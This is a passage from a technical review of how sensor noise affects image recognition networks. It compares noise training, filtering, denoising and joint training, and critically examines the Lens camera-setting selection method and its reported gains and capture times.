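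The paper's advice on vision transformers, which cut the picture into square patches, is less convincing. Kim and colleagues recommend large patches because models that use them rise in the ranking when noise is added, but models that start near the bottom have more room to rise. In one family of otherwise matching models, accuracy under noise was 73.5% with patches of 8 by 8 pixels, 71.2% with 16 by 16 and 65.3% with 32 by 32. The model with the smallest patches also lost the fewest percentage points when noise was added.

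There is better evidence for using smaller input images. Shrinking an image from 384 to 224 pixels per side should reduce the variance of noise that is independent between pixels to about 34% of its original value. One transformer scored 60.9% on noisy images at the smaller size and 54.9% at the larger, although it scored higher at the larger size on clean images. Scores in other pairs of models differed by less than a point, and in a few pairs the score was higher at the larger size.

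The paper's last recommendation concerns the constants that software uses to scale a picture before it enters a network. The software subtracts a mean from each colour value and divides by a standard deviation. CLIP-type models, which learn from captioned pictures, usually divide by about 0.26, whereas many other transformers divide by 0.5. Dividing by 0.5 while retraining one CLIP model on pet photographs raised its accuracy under noise from 76.3% to 87.2%.

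Kim and colleagues explain this with an upper limit on how much a pixel change can affect the output. This limit is 1.91 times as high with the smaller constants. But scaling multiplies the picture and the noise by the same factor, so the SNR is unchanged. For a transformer pretrained with the constant 0.5, switching to the CLIP constants lowered accuracy under noise by only about 1 point. The effect evidently depends on how the pretrained weights respond to contrast, which the upper limit does not capture.

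### Filtering noise before recognition

Event cameras produce false events at a rate that depends on brightness, temperature and the sensor's settings. In *Learning from Noise*, Kowalczyk, Jeziorek and Kryjak (2025) directly compared training on this noise with removing it. They added artificial false events to recordings and tested four types of network on three datasets.

They trained each network on the original recordings, on filtered recordings, on recordings with one false event per pixel per second, or on recordings with a false-event rate chosen at random for each one, which could be zero. The table shows a convolutional network's percentage accuracy at telling cars from background, averaged over all the noise levels tested. The neighbour filter deletes events with no other event nearby in space and time. The neural filter is a separate network that classifies each event as real or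 false.

| Training data | No filter | Neighbour filter | Neural filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.6 | 68.9 | 79.9 |
| Filtered | 64.8 | 76.1 | 80.9 |
| One noise level | 78.9 | 87.5 | 77.9 |
| Random noise levels | 91.7 | 89.5 | 82.7 |

Training with one noise level worked well near that level and badly elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 16.4 points across the test levels. Training with random levels reduced the standard deviation to 0.4 points. On recordings without added noise, performance was at most 1% lower on average than with training on filtered data.

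Filtering helped the networks that had not learned to handle noise, but made the best network worse. The neural filter did the most harm because it also deleted many real events. The same pattern held for two of the other three network types, though the losses were sometimes tiny. The exception was a graph network, which links nearby events and whose accuracy on the car data rose from 71.4% to 76.8% with a third filter.

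The experiment favours training on noise over filtering in two ways. The artificial noise in the main tests came from the same model as the training noise. The networks trained on random noise levels had also seen only unfiltered events, so part of the accuracy lost with filtering may come from this mismatch. Filters also reduce the amount of data to process, and Kowalczyk and colleagues point out that this can save power even if accuracy does not improve.

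The bird study found something similar with ordinary pictures. A very mild blur improved AlexNet's accuracy only when the noise was strong, such as when more than 2% of the pixels were black. It reduced accuracy on clean pictures, and a wider blur made the results much worse.

### When denoising removes useful detail

A denoiser can only estimate scene information missing from the noisy picture, based on the images it was trained on. Denoising improves recognition when it makes the picture more like the images the recognition network was trained on, but reduces accuracy when it removes detail needed for recognition.

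Suppose the feathers that distinguish two birds form a fine pattern with a standard deviation of 2 units, and the noise in that pattern has a standard deviation of 8. A denoiser that may only scale the pattern minimizes the mean squared error by multiplying it by

$$\frac{2^2}{2^2+8^2}\approx 0.06.$$

The mean squared error falls from 64 to 3.8, which improves PSNR in that pattern by 12 decibels, but the feathers almost vanish. Scaling alone destroys no information, because it shrinks feathers and noise equally, but rounding to whole units then erases much of what is left. This denoiser would help a network that recognizes birds mainly by their outline and hurt one that needs the feathers.

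Joint training addresses this by letting recognition errors shape the denoiser. If $h$ is the denoiser, $g$ the recognition network, $y$ the noisy picture, $x$ the clean one and $t$ the label, training can minimize

$$L\big(g(h(y)),t\big)+\lambda\lVert h(y)-x\rVert^2.$$

With a large $\lambda$, the result is close to an ordinary denoiser. With $\lambda=0$, the denoiser becomes extra layers of the recognition network, and its output need not look like a picture. In the bird example, the first term would penalize the denoiser for erasing the feathers. But joint training needs labeled noisy pictures and ties the denoiser to one recognition network.

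Recognizing objects directly from raw images avoids the camera's denoising, which may remove detail. The noise in raw images is also nearly independent between pixels, which makes it easier to average away. Pais and colleagues tested a raw-image detector that kept most of its accuracy at very low electron counts once the gain was adjusted. Developers who want a separate denoiser have a similar reason to apply it early, since BM3D scored more than 3 decibels higher on raw images than on converted ones. However, labelled raw images are scarce, and some phones smooth even their raw files.

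These results come from different cameras, networks and tasks, so they do not establish which of the three approaches is best. A fair test would use the same noisy photographs, labels and network size for all three.

### Choosing the shot the model prefers

Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, leave the network unchanged and control the camera instead. Their method, Lens, works as follows:

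1. Choose $K$ combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture.
2. Photograph the scene once with each combination.
3. Run the recognition network on all $K$ photographs together.
4. Keep the photograph on which the network is most confident, and use its label.

Confidence is the highest class probability the network assigns. If $x_p$ is the photograph taken with settings $p$, Lens selects

$$\hat p=\arg\max_{p}\ \max_{c}\ P(c\mid x_p),$$

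where $c$ runs over the classes. It needs no labels and no extra training. The choice can differ between networks and scenes, and the selected picture may look too dark or too bright to a person.

Baek and colleagues tested Lens on ImageNet-ES and on a new collection, ImageNet-ES Diverse. For the new collection, the team printed 1,000 pictures instead of showing them on a screen, and photographed them in a small dark room with two lamps, using six combinations of lamp brightness. Prints only reflect light, so the lamps affect the photographs much more than they would with a screen. The team used 27 manual settings and five automatic exposures under each combination, which produced 192,000 photographs.

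The table shows accuracy in percent. "Best fixed" is the setting with the highest average accuracy over all models and both test sets. The last column counts a picture as correct if the network classifies at least one of its 27 manual shots correctly, so it gives the highest accuracy that any selection method could achieve.

| Test set and model | Auto exposure | Random setting | Best fixed | Lens | Any shot correct |
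|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse, ResNet-50 | 17.6 | 12.0 | 38.2 | 43.3 | 63.1 |
| Diverse, DINOv2-g | 62.8 | 35.3 | 82.5 | 82.9 | 92.8 |
| Diverse, average of 12 models | 34.2 | 21.4 | 58.3 | 59.8 | 77.3 |
| ImageNet-ES, average of 12 models | 59.8 | 65.6 | 73.4 | 85.6 | 95.4 |

The gain of up to 47.58% that the paper reports is the difference in percentage points between Lens and a random camera setting, for DINOv2-g on the Diverse set. Random settings are an unrealistic baseline. Compared with auto exposure, the same model gained 20 points. Even that may overstate the benefit of Lens, because the dark surroundings probably caused auto exposure to work poorly, as they seem to have done in ImageNet-ES.

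On the Diverse set, Lens beat the best fixed setting by an average of only 1.5 points, and it did slightly worse for three of the 12 models. The gap is 12 points on ImageNet-ES, but that fixed setting is a compromise between a bright screen and dim prints. With a setting chosen for ImageNet-ES alone, ResNet-50 scored 80.1%, slightly above its 78.6% with Lens, so most of the gain comes from avoiding bad exposures. Lens is still more practical because it finds a good exposure without labels, whereas the fixed settings were chosen using the test labels.

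Adapting the network to auto-exposed pictures was far less effective than Lens. On ImageNet-ES, a small ResNet-18 scored 39% unadjusted, between 31% and 34% with three methods that adjust the network during use, and 74% with Lens.

### What 0.16 seconds covers

The reported capture time of 0.16 seconds is for a faster version of Lens that takes only the 18 shots with the shortest exposures. This version did as well as the full one on ImageNet-ES. On the Diverse set, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 34.6% to 25.1% and EfficientNet-B0's from 39.6% to 31.4%, probably because the dim prints often needed the long exposures that the faster version leaves out. Both networks still did better than with auto exposure, which gave 13.1% and 19.9%.

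The time also appears to include only the exposures. Nine exposures of 1/1000 second and nine of 1/60 second add up to 0.159 seconds, and adding nine of 1/4 second gives the 2.41 seconds reported for all 27 shots. A real camera also needs time to change its settings and read out each picture. Taking 18 shots in 0.16 seconds would require more than 110 frames per second.

### Confident mistakes and moving scenes

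Lens works only if the network is usually more confident when it is right. This held well enough in the tests for confidence to beat four scores designed to detect unfamiliar pictures by an average of 20.7 points. But on the Diverse set, Lens averages 17.5 points below the last column of the table. The gap comes from cases where at least one shot gave the right label but the network was more confident about a wrong one. Some of those right labels were probably lucky guesses that no method could have identified.

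Choosing the maximum also means that each extra shot adds a chance of a confident mistake. If that chance were 2% per shot and the shots were independent, 18 shots would contain at least one such mistake about 30% of the time. Real shots of the same scene are not independent, so this figure is only illustrative. The added risk may help explain why EfficientNet-B0 scored slightly higher on ImageNet-ES with 18 shots than with all 27.

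Baek and colleagues acknowledge that overconfident networks could mislead the method. High confidence does not guarantee a stable answer either. Rodner and colleagues found that the bird pictures whose scores changed most under very slight noise were ones the network had classified with high confidence when they were clean. They typically showed birds with little contrast. A system could check for this by estimating how much noise would move the score. For independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance of the score $s$ is approximately

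$$\sigma^2\lVert\nabla_x s\rVert^2,$$

which takes one backward pass through the network to compute.

Both test sets also show flat pictures that do not move. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 22 centimetres in 0.16 seconds and 35 centimetres during a single 1/4-second exposure. With a subject moving like this, the shots would show different scenes. The longest exposures would have the least relative shot noise, because they collect the most light, but they would also be the most blurred. Lens might still choose well among them, since blur usually lowers confidence too, but neither test set can show whether it does.
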